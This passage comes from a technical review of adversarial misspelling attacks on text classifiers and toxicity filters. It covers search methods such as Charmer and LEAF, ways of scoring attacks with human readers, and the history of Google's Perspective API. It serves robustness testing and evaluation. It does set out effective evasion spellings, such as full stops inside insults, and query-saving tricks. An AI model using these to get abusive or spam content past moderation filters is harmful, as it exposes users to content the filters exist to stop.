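Abad Rocamora and colleagues are right that a real evader doesn't follow such rules, since people type "pr1ze" and put full stops inside words. But the rules also help to preserve meaning. Without the rule about first letters, a program can turn "a dull film" into "a full film" with one edit. It would then be reasonable for the classifier to stop labelling the review negative, but the test would count that as a successful attack. They accept that an edit may destroy one word as long as the sentence keeps its meaning, which they check with a program that compares the original and altered sentences. Charmer's film reviews scored 0.90 out of 1 on average,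 but a short review can score well on such a measure even if its one important word has changed. The 100% success rate therefore probably overestimates how often readable, meaning-preserving misspellings exist, although the gap between 0.96% and 98.09% is too large for this to explain all of it.

### What each search costs

The table compares the four programs using the results from their own papers. The query counts are for altering the first word of the seven-word review, and the HotFlip count assumes that the model reads characters.

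| Program | Access needed | Queries | Data and model | Edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | scores | 9 | AG's News, word-reading LSTM | up to 30 | accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3% |
| TextBugger | scores | 11 | IMDB film reviews, Amazon and Microsoft services | limited by similarity, not by number | 100% success |
| HotFlip | all parameters | 1, plus a backward pass | AG's News, character-reading network | up to 10% of characters | about 98% success |
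| Charmer | scores for every label | 617 (Charmer-Fast: 85) | SST-2, BERT | 1.5 on average | 100% success |

The results in the last column are not comparable with one another. TextBugger succeeded every time in its own paper but only 42% to 69% of the time on the film reviews in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests. The tests used different models, and IMDB reviews, which can run to a paragraph or more, give the program more words to alter.

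Access to the parameters does not guarantee a stronger attack. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a gradient-based attack for models that read word pieces. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran it on BERT with the news stories, and it succeeded on 86.7% of them. It took 174 seconds per story, compared with about 9 seconds for Charmer and less than one for DeepWordBug.

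Several of the targets are out of date. LSTMs and the character networks of 2017 and 2018 are no longer a normal choice for a new text classifier, so the DeepWordBug and HotFlip figures are weak evidence about a filter built today. Amazon and Microsoft told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problems in their next versions, so the 2018 results may not hold for their current services. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and much more capable models have replaced it. The BERT and RoBERTa results are the most useful of the older figures, because small models of this type need little enough compute to run on every message. None of these papers tested a large language model released after 2023, so the success rate of a search like Charmer on a current one is unknown.

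Searching on a substitute model helps an evader only if the same spellings also fool the real filter. DeepWordBug's heavily altered texts transferred well, lowering the accuracy of other LSTMs from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Charmer's success rate was considerably lower when it attacked a different model from the one it had searched, probably because it makes so few edits. One or two changes may exploit a quirk of one model, while 30 misspelled words damage the evidence that any model would use.

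### Newer searches

LEAF, the most direct successor to Charmer, makes the search faster. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Robustness in Both Domains* because they needed a fast attack to train CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on altered text. LEAF tries a space in 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and tries 50 random characters there. An edit takes 100 queries whether the text has 20 characters or 800. Attacking 128 texts took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer and 15 for its fast version. The researchers still used Charmer for the final tests, since a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. With one edit per text, Charmer reduced the accuracy of a standard CLIP model on AG's News to 44.5%.

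*AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) ranks words without scores, using explanation tools, which highlight the words that most influenced a classifier's decision. It replaces characters in the highlighted words with similar-looking ones and tries to keep the highlighting unchanged, so that a person checking the explanation notices nothing odd. It altered about two characters per text and succeeded up to 80% of the time, with the best result against BERT on questions from Yahoo Answers. It reached 79% on news stories against CANINE, a model that reads characters, so reading characters does not by itself protect a model. The other models, which included GPT-2 and several relatives of BERT, were all several years old.

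A moderated site that tells users which word caused a block spares them the ranking step in AdvChar's method. Roblox does this whenever it masks a word with hash marks. A user with five attempts can then use all five on that word.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, question whether programs should rank words. Their program replaces whole words rather than misspelling them, but the search problem is the same. It starts with 60 altered versions of a text, each with up to five random replacements, then combines and alters the most successful ones for up to 20 rounds. In the best case it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, a program that follows a ranking, cut it to 27.6%. A search that starts from random words can find combinations of replacements that a ranking misses.

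Some of that advantage, though, comes from the program altering almost twice as many words as BAE and choosing replacements that fit the surrounding words but did not have to mean the same as the originals. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, "green grapes" becomes "green apples". In the same way, "dull" could become "good". Nobody appears to have published a comparison for misspellings in which a ranked search and a combining search have the same number of edits and queries.

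*Antares-Smaug* (2026) suggests that counting tokens could help a tester choose damaging edits with few queries. It compares 16 ways of altering characters on three models and finds that edits that create more extra tokens generally do more damage, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.96 (1 would mean exactly the same order). One model lost 72% of its correct answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, and 5.7% when 10% of the letters were replaced with Cyrillic look-alikes. A tester who knows which tokeniser a filter uses could generate all 231 forms of "dull" offline, count the tokens in each, and submit only those with the most.

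This shortcut is untested for single edits. Most of the 16 alterations changed many characters at once, and heavier alterations would probably create more tokens and do more damage even if the extra tokens don't cause the damage. Token counts also can't identify which word to alter, so the tester would still need one query per word to rank them, or a filter that shows which word it blocked.

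## Checking readability and calculating the scores

The success rates of programs that search for ways to fool a classifier include every text whose label changed, even if nobody can read it. Changing "claim your prize" to "clxqm yxur pqzze" may get a message past a spam filter, but the spammer gains nothing if no customer understands the offer. An altered text should count against a filter only if people can still understand the original meaning.

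An edit can also leave a text easy to read but change its meaning, which is harder to notice. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) gives an example from a test of fact-checking classifiers. A program changed one digit in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film, making the year 1987. The classifier accepted the original claim but rejected the altered one. This usually counts as a successful attack, although the classifier was right to reject the altered claim because it is false.

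### Inner and outer letters

Words with scrambled inner letters stay readable, but they slow the reader down. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres*, timed college students as they read sentences with swapped letters. Swaps inside words slowed the students by about 11%, those at the ends by about 26%, and those at the beginnings by about 36%.

A tester who wants readable text without much checking can therefore leave first letters unchanged, and last letters too if possible. But this rule excludes spellings that evaders use, and it does not protect the meaning, since "fiend" keeps both outer letters of "friend". The students also read whole sentences, where the other words help, and they saw only swapped letters. Symbols and missing letters may be harder to read, as the crowd workers' verdicts in *NoisyHate* suggest. It is safer to allow changes to any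 letter and ask people to read the results.

### Asking people to read the altered texts

The readers should match those named in the threat model. Unlike the *NoisyHate* workers, they should not see the original first, because once someone has seen "prize", almost any similar string looks readable.

Two questions cover what a tester needs to know:

1. What does this message say? Please type it in ordinary spelling.
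2. Does it break the rule below?

Asking readers to type what they read is a stricter test than asking whether a comment is abusive, because they can guess that from its tone without making out the altered word. The set also needs harmless messages, or readers will soon learn to answer "yes" every time.

For *TaeBench*, a collection of altered toxic comments, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) asked readers whether each text was toxic and whether it seemed natural. They told the readers to apply a written definition of "toxic" instead of their own intuition, which makes the answers easier to compare. The naturalness question suits a test of deliberate misspelling less well, because the guidance asked readers to consider whether the writer seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning. "Pr1ze" looks deliberate but is perfectly readable, so a tester who discarded every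 such text would remove the disguises the test is meant to cover. Naturalness matters only if the threat model requires the changes to go unnoticed.

The number of texts to check depends on how precise the answer must be. If a share $p$ of the altered texts is unreadable, a random sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

texts to estimate that share to within $m$ either way, with 95% confidence. If about 20% are unreadable, a margin of five percentage points takes 246 texts, and a sample of 100 gives a margin of about eight points. Each kind of alteration needs its own sample, because a readable majority of doubled letters can hide a lot of unreadable deletions.

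At least two people should read each text, and preferably three. The share of texts on which they agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two readers judge 100 texts. Both call 85 readable, both call 5 unreadable, and they disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time, but since each of them calls 90% of the texts readable, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

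$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is only moderate. A low value usually means that the question is vague or that many texts are borderline. Zhu and colleagues accepted a label when all three readers agreed and had a fourth reader settle the rest. A tester who does the same should also publish the share of texts that went to the fourth reader.

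### Altered comments that were no longer toxic

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToxicTrap, a family of programs that misspell words or replace them with near-synonyms until a toxicity classifier labels the comment harmless. Software limited the changes to 10% of the words and required the altered comment to stay similar to the original. The programs got up to 99.7% of the toxic comments that a small relative of BERT had caught past that classifier.

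Some of these successes are doubtful. In one tweet, a language model suggested replacing an insult with "child", which left nothing offensive for the classifier to find. Bespalov and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's replacements were not toxic in two of their examples.

Two members of that team later worked on *TaeBench*, which used human readers to measure the problem. Zhu and colleagues ran 25 programs, including DeepWordBug, TextBugger and 20 versions of ToxicTrap, and collected 936,742 altered texts that each fooled a substitute classifier. They then filtered the collection in four steps and had people read 200 random texts from each stage.

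| Stage | Texts left | Still toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Exact duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Text judged harmless by two models removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Roughly one in nine of the raw "successes" was no longer toxic, and one in five did not look like something a person would write. In one example, a program replaced "idiots" with "organisations" and "stupidity" with "achievements".

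Zhu and colleagues kept only 28% of the raw texts, but the rest were not necessarily invalid, since almost half of the raw texts were duplicates. The last step removed about 137,000 texts, and the readers' figures imply that roughly 100,000 of them were toxic. The texts an automatic filter removes therefore need checking as well as those it keeps. With 200 texts per stage, the improvement in naturalness from 79.6% to 86.0% is within the margin of error, while the improvement in toxicity is just outside it.

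These figures combine misspellings with word replacements. All the invalid examples that Zhu and colleagues print come from replaced words, so the share of misspelled comments that stayed toxic may be higher. The grammar step also makes the collection less like real abuse, much of which is ungrammatical.

### How much disguise a message can bear

Fillies and colleagues tested how disguising more of a sentence affects evasion and understanding. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, each 10 to 15 words long, and confirmed that GPT-4o classified them as misinformation. GPT-4o also picked the six words in each sentence that mattered most to its classification. A researcher then altered one to five of these words, starting with the most important, using each of the seven strategies that Fillies and Paschke described. Applying seven strategies at five levels of alteration to 20 sentences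 produced 700 altered items.

Fillies and colleagues ran two tests on seven language models. In the detection test, each model judged three times whether a statement contained misinformation, and the majority answer counted. In the understanding test, the model tried to restore each altered word, which counted as understood if the answer was at least 95% similar to the original. No people took part, so the models were used to represent both the readers and the filter.

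They fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results to estimate how many altered words brought the rate down to half. The table gives the estimates for GPT-4o-mini, one of the smaller models.

| Strategy | Altered words before it missed half the statements | Altered words before it failed to restore half the words |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that is not a word | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Respelling by sound | 5.2 | more than 5 |
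| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Misspelling that makes another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

On average, 2.7 code words were enough to hide half of the statements from GPT-4o-mini, but this estimate is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives 3.7. The averages for the other six models range from 1.7 to 2.7, and the two lowest are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which are newer than GPT-4o-mini. Non-word misspellings were much less effective than code words against all seven models. GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the statements when five words were misspelled this way.

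This is good evidence that language models of this kind can read common misspellings. It is weaker evidence about false positives, because all 20 sentences were false. A model that labelled everything misinformation would have scored perfectly, and a sentence's odd appearance may also have prompted that label.

Fillies and colleagues call the limit of useful disguise the "majority understandable modulation" point. It is the level of alteration beyond which most of the intended readers no longer understand the message. They describe the share of readers who understand a text with $d$ altered words as

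$$U(d) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(d-\beta)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of altered words at which half the readers are lost and $\alpha$ sets how steeply understanding falls. Readers who share slang have a higher $\beta$, so the point differs from one community to another. If $D(d)$ is the chance that the filter catches the text, the writer's best level is the one that makes $U(d)(1-D(d))$ largest, and this usually lies just below $\beta$. Fillies and colleagues also use the term for the level at which most models stop detecting misinformation. The 2.7 code words are a threshold of that sort and say nothing directly about human understanding.

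GPT-4o-mini's results show why a model is a poor substitute for human readers. When a sentence contained one code word, the model restored the original only 40% of the time, and the fitted detection curve gives such a sentence about a 7% chance of escaping detection. Multiplying the two gives about a 3% chance that the sentence both escapes and is understood, and adding code words lowers it further. By that estimate, code words would be almost useless to a writer, yet TikTok users evidently understand "clock app", having learned it from other users. No model could have learned the experiment's code words that way, because a researcher made them up.

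The understanding test also required the model to restore the original word, not just its meaning. If a writer replaces "doctor" with "physician" and the model restores it as "medic", the answer may fail the 95% test even though the meaning is intact. This could explain why the model appears to stop understanding after less than one paraphrased word. Fillies and colleagues accept that experiments with people are still necessary. Until someone runs them, the right-hand column of the table measures what GPT-4o-mini can decode, and the number of code words that human readers tolerate is unknown.

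### From changed labels to a fair score

Suppose a tester has 1,000 toxic comments and a filter that catches 900 of them. A search program alters the 900 and gets 450 past the filter, but readers find 90 of those unreadable. That leaves 360 valid successes.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before the attack | toxic comments caught / all toxic comments | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
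| Raw attack success rate | changed labels / comments caught before | 450 / 900 = 50% |
| Valid attack success rate | readable changed labels / comments caught before | 360 / 900 = 40% |
| Recall under attack | toxic comments still caught / all toxic comments | 540 / 1,000 = 54% |

Recall on the harmful class is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches. The attack success rate leaves out the 100 comments that the filter missed before the attack, because nobody needs to disguise those. This can make a weak filter look strong. If another filter catches only 100 of the 1,000 comments and an attack makes it miss 20 of those, the success rate is 20%, but recall under attack is 8%.

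Some researchers use a different denominator. Zhu and colleagues count every altered comment that a classifier misses, whether or not it caught the original. In the example, their method would give 550 out of 1,000, or 55%, instead of 50%, assuming the classifier still misses the 100 comments it missed before they were altered. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states the denominator.

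Recall is 54% if the 90 unreadable versions count as failed attacks. Counting them that way is reasonable, but the program stopped as soon as the label changed and might have found a readable version if it had continued. If it could have done so for all 90 comments, recall under attack would be 45%. The tester can settle this by rerunning the search on those comments and rejecting the spellings that readers failed to understand.

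Reading only a sample of the texts adds a margin of error to the readability check. If people read 100 of the 450 texts and find 20 unreadable, the valid success rate is between 36% and 44%. With only 450 texts, it is worth reading them all.

Robust accuracy is the share of all texts, including harmless ones, that the filter still labels correctly under the attacks tried. Suppose the test also has 9,000 harmless comments, the filter wrongly flags 180 of them, and nobody alters these comments. The attack then lowers accuracy from (900 + 8,820) / 10,000, or 97.2%, to (540 + 8,820) / 10,000, or 93.6%. The drop looks small because harmless comments make up 90% of the set, even though almost half of the toxic comments now get through. Recall under attack is usually more informative for a filter.

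The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, here 180 out of 9,000, or 2%. A defence that raises it by one percentage point adds 90 wrong flags. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many toxic comments are disguised. Suppose the defence catches 150 of the 360 readable evasions, which raises recall under attack from 54% to 69%. The test assumes that every toxic comment is disguised. If people disguise only 5% of them, the defence catches seven or eight more comments per 1,000 toxic ones and still wrongly flags 90 more harmless ones. The extra catches equal the extra wrong flags only when people disguise about 60% of toxic comments.

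*TaeBench* shows how misleading a miss rate or a false-positive rate can be alone. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that Zhu and colleagues ran with GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed 8.9% of the altered toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, while Meta's Llama Guard missed 77.2%. But NeMo Guardrails wrongly flagged 60.3% of the altered harmless comments, and Llama Guard flagged 3.5%. These are not ordinary false-positive rates, because Zhu and colleagues had selected harmless comments that fooled a substitute classifier. Still, much of NeMo Guardrails' advantage may come from flagging too many comments. A fair comparison measures each filter's recall at the threshold that gives the same false-positive rate on ordinary messages.

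Query count, the last measure, is the number of submissions the attack makes per text. Bespalov and colleagues found that a thorough search beat their classifier on 99.68% of comments with an average of 659 queries, while a simpler search that began by ranking the words beat it on 99.27% with an average of 48. The success rates are nearly equal, but a site that cuts users off after 100 attempts would stop many of the thorough searches and few of the simpler ones. The average should include failed attempts, which often use the most queries.

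### BODEGA

Przybyła and colleagues combined success and similarity into a single number, the BODEGA score, for a benchmark on misinformation. For an original text $x$ and its altered version $x^*$,

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x^*) = \text{Con} \times \text{Sem} \times \text{Char}$$

Con, the confusion score, is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it did not. Sem is a rating of how similar the two texts are in meaning, produced by a language model trained to compare sentences. Char is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance between the texts to the length of the longer one. The final figure is the average over all the texts attacked, including failed attacks.

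For example, changing "claim your prize" to "claim your pr1ze" is one edit in 16 characters, so Char is 0.94. If the label changes and Sem is 0.80, the text scores 0.75. If the attack scores 0.75 on half of the texts and fails on the rest, its overall score is about 0.38.

The design avoids an arbitrary limit on edits because heavier changes score lower. But very different attacks can get the same total score, as in the table below. The table compares DeepWordBug, which edits characters, with BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words using suggestions from BERT. Przybyła and colleagues averaged the results over four classifiers.

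| Task | Program | Labels changed | Sem | Char | BODEGA | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news articles | DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 391 |
| Partisan news articles | BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |
| Propaganda in single sentences | DeepWordBug | 26% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 27 |
| Propaganda in single sentences | BERT-ATTACK | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 76 |
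| Rumours in Twitter threads | DeepWordBug | 19% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 236 |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | BERT-ATTACK | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 860 |

DeepWordBug on news and BERT-ATTACK on rumours both score 0.25, but DeepWordBug's score comes from a few gentle changes and BERT-ATTACK's from many that did more damage to the meaning. The three parts of the score are therefore more useful than their product. For misspellings, Char also misses some changes because Przybyła and colleagues ignore differences in capitals and spacing, so "DemocRATs" would count as unchanged.

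Larger models were not safer by this measure. On fact checking, the best attack designed only to get false claims past the classifier scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a much larger Google model from 2024.

Przybyła and colleagues also read 80 altered texts from one strong attack on one weak classifier, taking the 20 with the highest scores from each of four tasks. They judged that 66 (82.5%) kept the original meaning, including all 20 propaganda sentences but only 12 of the 20 rumour threads. The 1986 film example did not keep its meaning, even though it had one of the highest scores in its group. Because the 80 texts were chosen for their high scores, the share among all successful attacks is probably lower. Przybyła and colleagues advise testers to read the results themselves.

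A later program did far worse with human judges. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that replaces or deletes whole words. On fact-checking texts, it changed the label that a RoBERTa classifier gave to every text, even though the classifier had trained on altered examples, and its BODEGA score was 0.82. Judges in a research competition read a sample of its output, nearly all of it from fact-checking texts tested against that classifier. They judged that 7% of the texts kept their meaning, 63% changed meaning and 30% made no sense. If the sample is representative, the raw success rate of 100% falls to a valid success rate of about 7%.

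Fazla and colleagues blame the language model that supplied the new words, because it chose words that fitted the sentence even if they meant the opposite. They suspect that deleted words caused most of the nonsense. A misspelling rarely turns a word into its opposite, so similarity scores may be closer to human judgments for character edits, though none of these studies measured this. A tester can still use a similarity score to decide which texts people should read first, as long as the valid success rate is calculated from the readers' judgments.

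## Testing Perspective, a live toxicity service, from 2017 to 2026

Recall and attack success rates describe only the version of a filter that was tested. People who send text to another company's service cannot save that version to test again later, as they could with their own classifier, and the company may replace the model without telling anyone. Google's Perspective is the best-documented example, because researchers attacked it with misspellings shortly after its launch in 2017 and kept testing it for years.

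### What Perspective scores and who used it

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built Perspective with Google's counter-abuse team. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the developers collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy". A model trained on those ratings then scored new comments. Later versions also scored insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity.

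In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that a Perspective score of 0.84 does not mean that 84% of readers would object, or that the comment is especially severe. Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, as few comment sections are, so each site had to find a suitable threshold using its own messages. Other researchers found that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so tests on long comments may have measured only their openings.

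Perspective was free, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb used it in their comment systems. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

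### Nine phrases in February 2017

Jigsaw's website let anyone type a phrase and see its score. On 24 February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took nine insulting phrases from the site's examples on climate change, Brexit and the US election. Perspective scored them between 79% and 91%. The researchers then misspelled the insults by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or putting full stops or spaces between letters, and the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. For example, "It's stupid and wrong" went from 89% to 17% when "stupid" became "stuipd".

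They also added "not" to each phrase, and the scores changed little. The nine negated phrases scored between 65% and 84%, with "It's not stupid and wrong" at 83%. One or two of the phrases are not entirely harmless, but most are false positives. Both results suggest that the score depended mainly on whether the model recognised an insulting word, regardless of what the rest of the sentence said about it.

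This was convincing evidence that the weakness existed, but a poor measure of its size. Even if the nine phrases had been a random sample of toxic comments, nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%, since $0.72^9$ is roughly 0.05. Instead, the researchers picked the phrases from a short list on the company's own site. They also tried different changes until the score dropped, without reporting how many attempts this took. However, they chose the edits to show a variety of errors rather than to reach the lowest possible score, so a more determined search might have lowered the scores further.

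Random misspellings worked less well. Hosseini and colleagues describe Perspective as "somewhat robust" to phrases whose toxic words they had altered at random, although they give no figures. Most misspelled or meaningless words scored 34% on their own, as they would if the model treated all unknown words alike.

A misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others too, so Hosseini and colleagues concluded that an evader could build a dictionary of successful spellings. The evader would then need very few queries per message, so limiting queries would offer little protection.

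### The same edits in 2018

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) made the same edits to the same nine phrases. The table shows both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Altered words | 2017, original phrase | 2017, altered | 2018, original phrase | 2018, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| st.upid | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
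| i.diots, un.educated | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| stuipd | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| id.iots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| mo.ron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| S c r e w | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that Jigsaw had updated the model. The edits lowered the score by an average of 0.72 in 2017 and 0.22 in 2018. In 2018, a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged eight of the nine altered phrases, but a site with a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged only three. Full stops were still the most effective edit. The five phrases altered only with full stops scored 0.61 on average, and the other four scored 0.86. Nine phrases are too few to be sure of the difference, but a tester with limited time would start with full stops.

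The average score of the unaltered phrases also rose, from 0.85 to 0.94. Comparing only the scores of the altered phrases would therefore overstate any improvement in handling misspellings.

The re-test used only spellings that Hosseini and colleagues had already published, in phrases from Jigsaw's own website. The results therefore don't show whether Jigsaw had made Perspective better at reading misspellings in general or had only dealt with those examples. Gröndahl and colleagues also tried one new attack on Perspective, which they had developed on seven other classifiers. It automatically changed the whole sentence without misspelling the insults, and it lowered the scores of all nine phrases to 0.37 or less. Perspective described anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be considered toxic. If they had only repeated the old edits, they would have concluded that Perspective was much more resistant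 to attack than it was.

### The new model and what Jigsaw claimed

Jigsaw's next known change was much larger. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a single multilingual model that reads bytes instead of word pieces. They give misspellings, emoji and obfuscation as one reason for the change.

Lees and colleagues tested the new model on English comments from Civil Comments. They listed readable substitutes for every letter, such as "4" or "@" for "a", and a program replaced each letter with a given probability, from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points. The program could also delete vowels. They compared a small version of the new model with the existing Perspective service and two other multilingual models, and had trained none of the four on text altered this way. All four did about equally well on clean text and worse as the rate rose, but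 the new model was the best at every rate above zero. When they then trained it on comments with 30% of the letters altered, its AUC returned to the clean level of 0.86.

The test provides little evidence about lightly disguised comments. Even at the lowest rate, 10% of letters, about 41% of five-letter words contain a change, and at 50% nearly all do. The program is also as likely to alter harmless words as insults. Lees and colleagues say they intended the data as a controlled way to compare models, not as a realistic sample of evasion. They report AUC, which doesn't show how many altered comments would have fallen below a site's threshold.

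The obfuscation test used a version of the new system with 102 million parameters, but the version Jigsaw launched on 9 December 2021, for ten additional languages, had 268 million. The languages that Perspective already supported, including English, stayed on their old models at launch, and Jigsaw planned to move them later. The published results on English misspellings therefore came from a model that was not yet scoring English comments.

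Outside researchers could easily miss this. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, describe the new model as the one deployed at the time and repeat Jigsaw's obfuscation results without re-testing them. They may have been right that it was deployed for English by then, but they could not have checked because Perspective had no public version number.

### Later independent tests

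The most useful independent result on spelling comes from *NoisyHate*, in which Perspective did best but still missed about a third of the misspelled comments. *NoisyHate* didn't compare Perspective before and after the new model was introduced, so it can't show how much of that performance is due to the new model.

Piedras and colleagues reported a much worse result for Perspective, but it isn't evidence about misspelling, because nearly all their examples use ordinary spelling. Their benchmark, SASS, has 250 short examples in ten categories, such as blackmail, sexual harassment and gaslighting. Perspective's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.08, and it caught only 5% of the examples that the three researchers had rated as toxic. A very low score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers wrote most of the examples to get past Perspective and kept 15 of the 25 in each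 category only after checking that Perspective had scored them as they wanted.

SASS is indirectly relevant to misspellings. Perspective flagged all 18 of the harmless examples that contained a swear word, including expressions of surprise and joy, so it evidently still relied heavily on particular words, as it had in 2017. Such a model can become very good at recognising disguised insults and still miss a threat that contains no insult. If misspelling stops working, people trying to get past the filter can write something unpleasant in correct English instead.

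### How silent retraining spoils a comparison

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective, since slang changes and the early models made silly mistakes. But Jigsaw kept no old versions available, which was a problem for testers. It ran an announcement group, but told users that it could not announce every update and that scores might change without warning.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how Perspective's scores had changed. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings that researchers give to language models to see whether they continue with something toxic. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023, the number above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They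 call this a 49% reduction, although these two counts give 46%.

Many of the changes were improvements. For example, "Are you developing an IoT product" scored 0.78 in 2020 and 0.02 in 2023. But the dataset still contained the old scores, and people were still using them.

Pozzobon and colleagues also re-scored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd for toxicity, although its outputs had not changed. For another system, a toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and Jigsaw had announced nothing that would explain the drop. The shifts differed between systems, so subtracting a constant would not correct old results.

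The same problem can easily ruin a misspelling test. If a dataset lists a comment's 2020 score as 0.84, and a version with one misspelled word gets 0.60 from Perspective today, the misspelling appears to have lowered the score by 0.24. But if the original comment would also score 0.62 today, the misspelling accounts for only 0.02 of that. Pozzobon and colleagues found a real case of this kind of error. The language models looked less toxic when the researchers combined old scores for the openings with new scores for the continuations than when they scored everything at the same time.

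Hartmann and colleagues show how many researchers this could affect. They found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it, 18 critiqued it and 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. They argue against depending on a company's tool, but acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it; its closed competitors may be no better.

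Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they also scored as much public data as they could before the service closed, covering 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Their archive contains the scores, an identifier for each text and the time of each query, but readers must get the texts from the original datasets. People will be able to use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored a misspelling that nobody submitted.

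### Closure and replacements

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will be available only until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and higher quotas in February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues, writing after they finished scoring in late August, give the same closing date, and Jigsaw appears to have announced no extension since.

Jigsaw names no successor, saying only that Perspective inspired various tools, and offers no help with migration. It says advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind. Discourse, which makes forum software, had an official plugin that used Perspective to warn people before they posted and to flag posts for moderators. According to a post on Discourse's support forum, customers now use an AI triage feature that they can adapt to each community. However, another user found that one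 of Google's smaller language models was not good enough for his forum.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the main alternatives and found problems with each of them:

- Detoxify is open-source, so a tester can save a copy and run the same version for years. It learned from Jigsaw's public competition data, though, and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its own documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer meant.
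- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories. Users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so OpenAI can change the model behind it just as Jigsaw did.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are models that anyone can download, and they judge text against a written policy. The operator can change the policy, but each change to its wording creates what is in effect a new classifier, and people rarely keep track of the versions.

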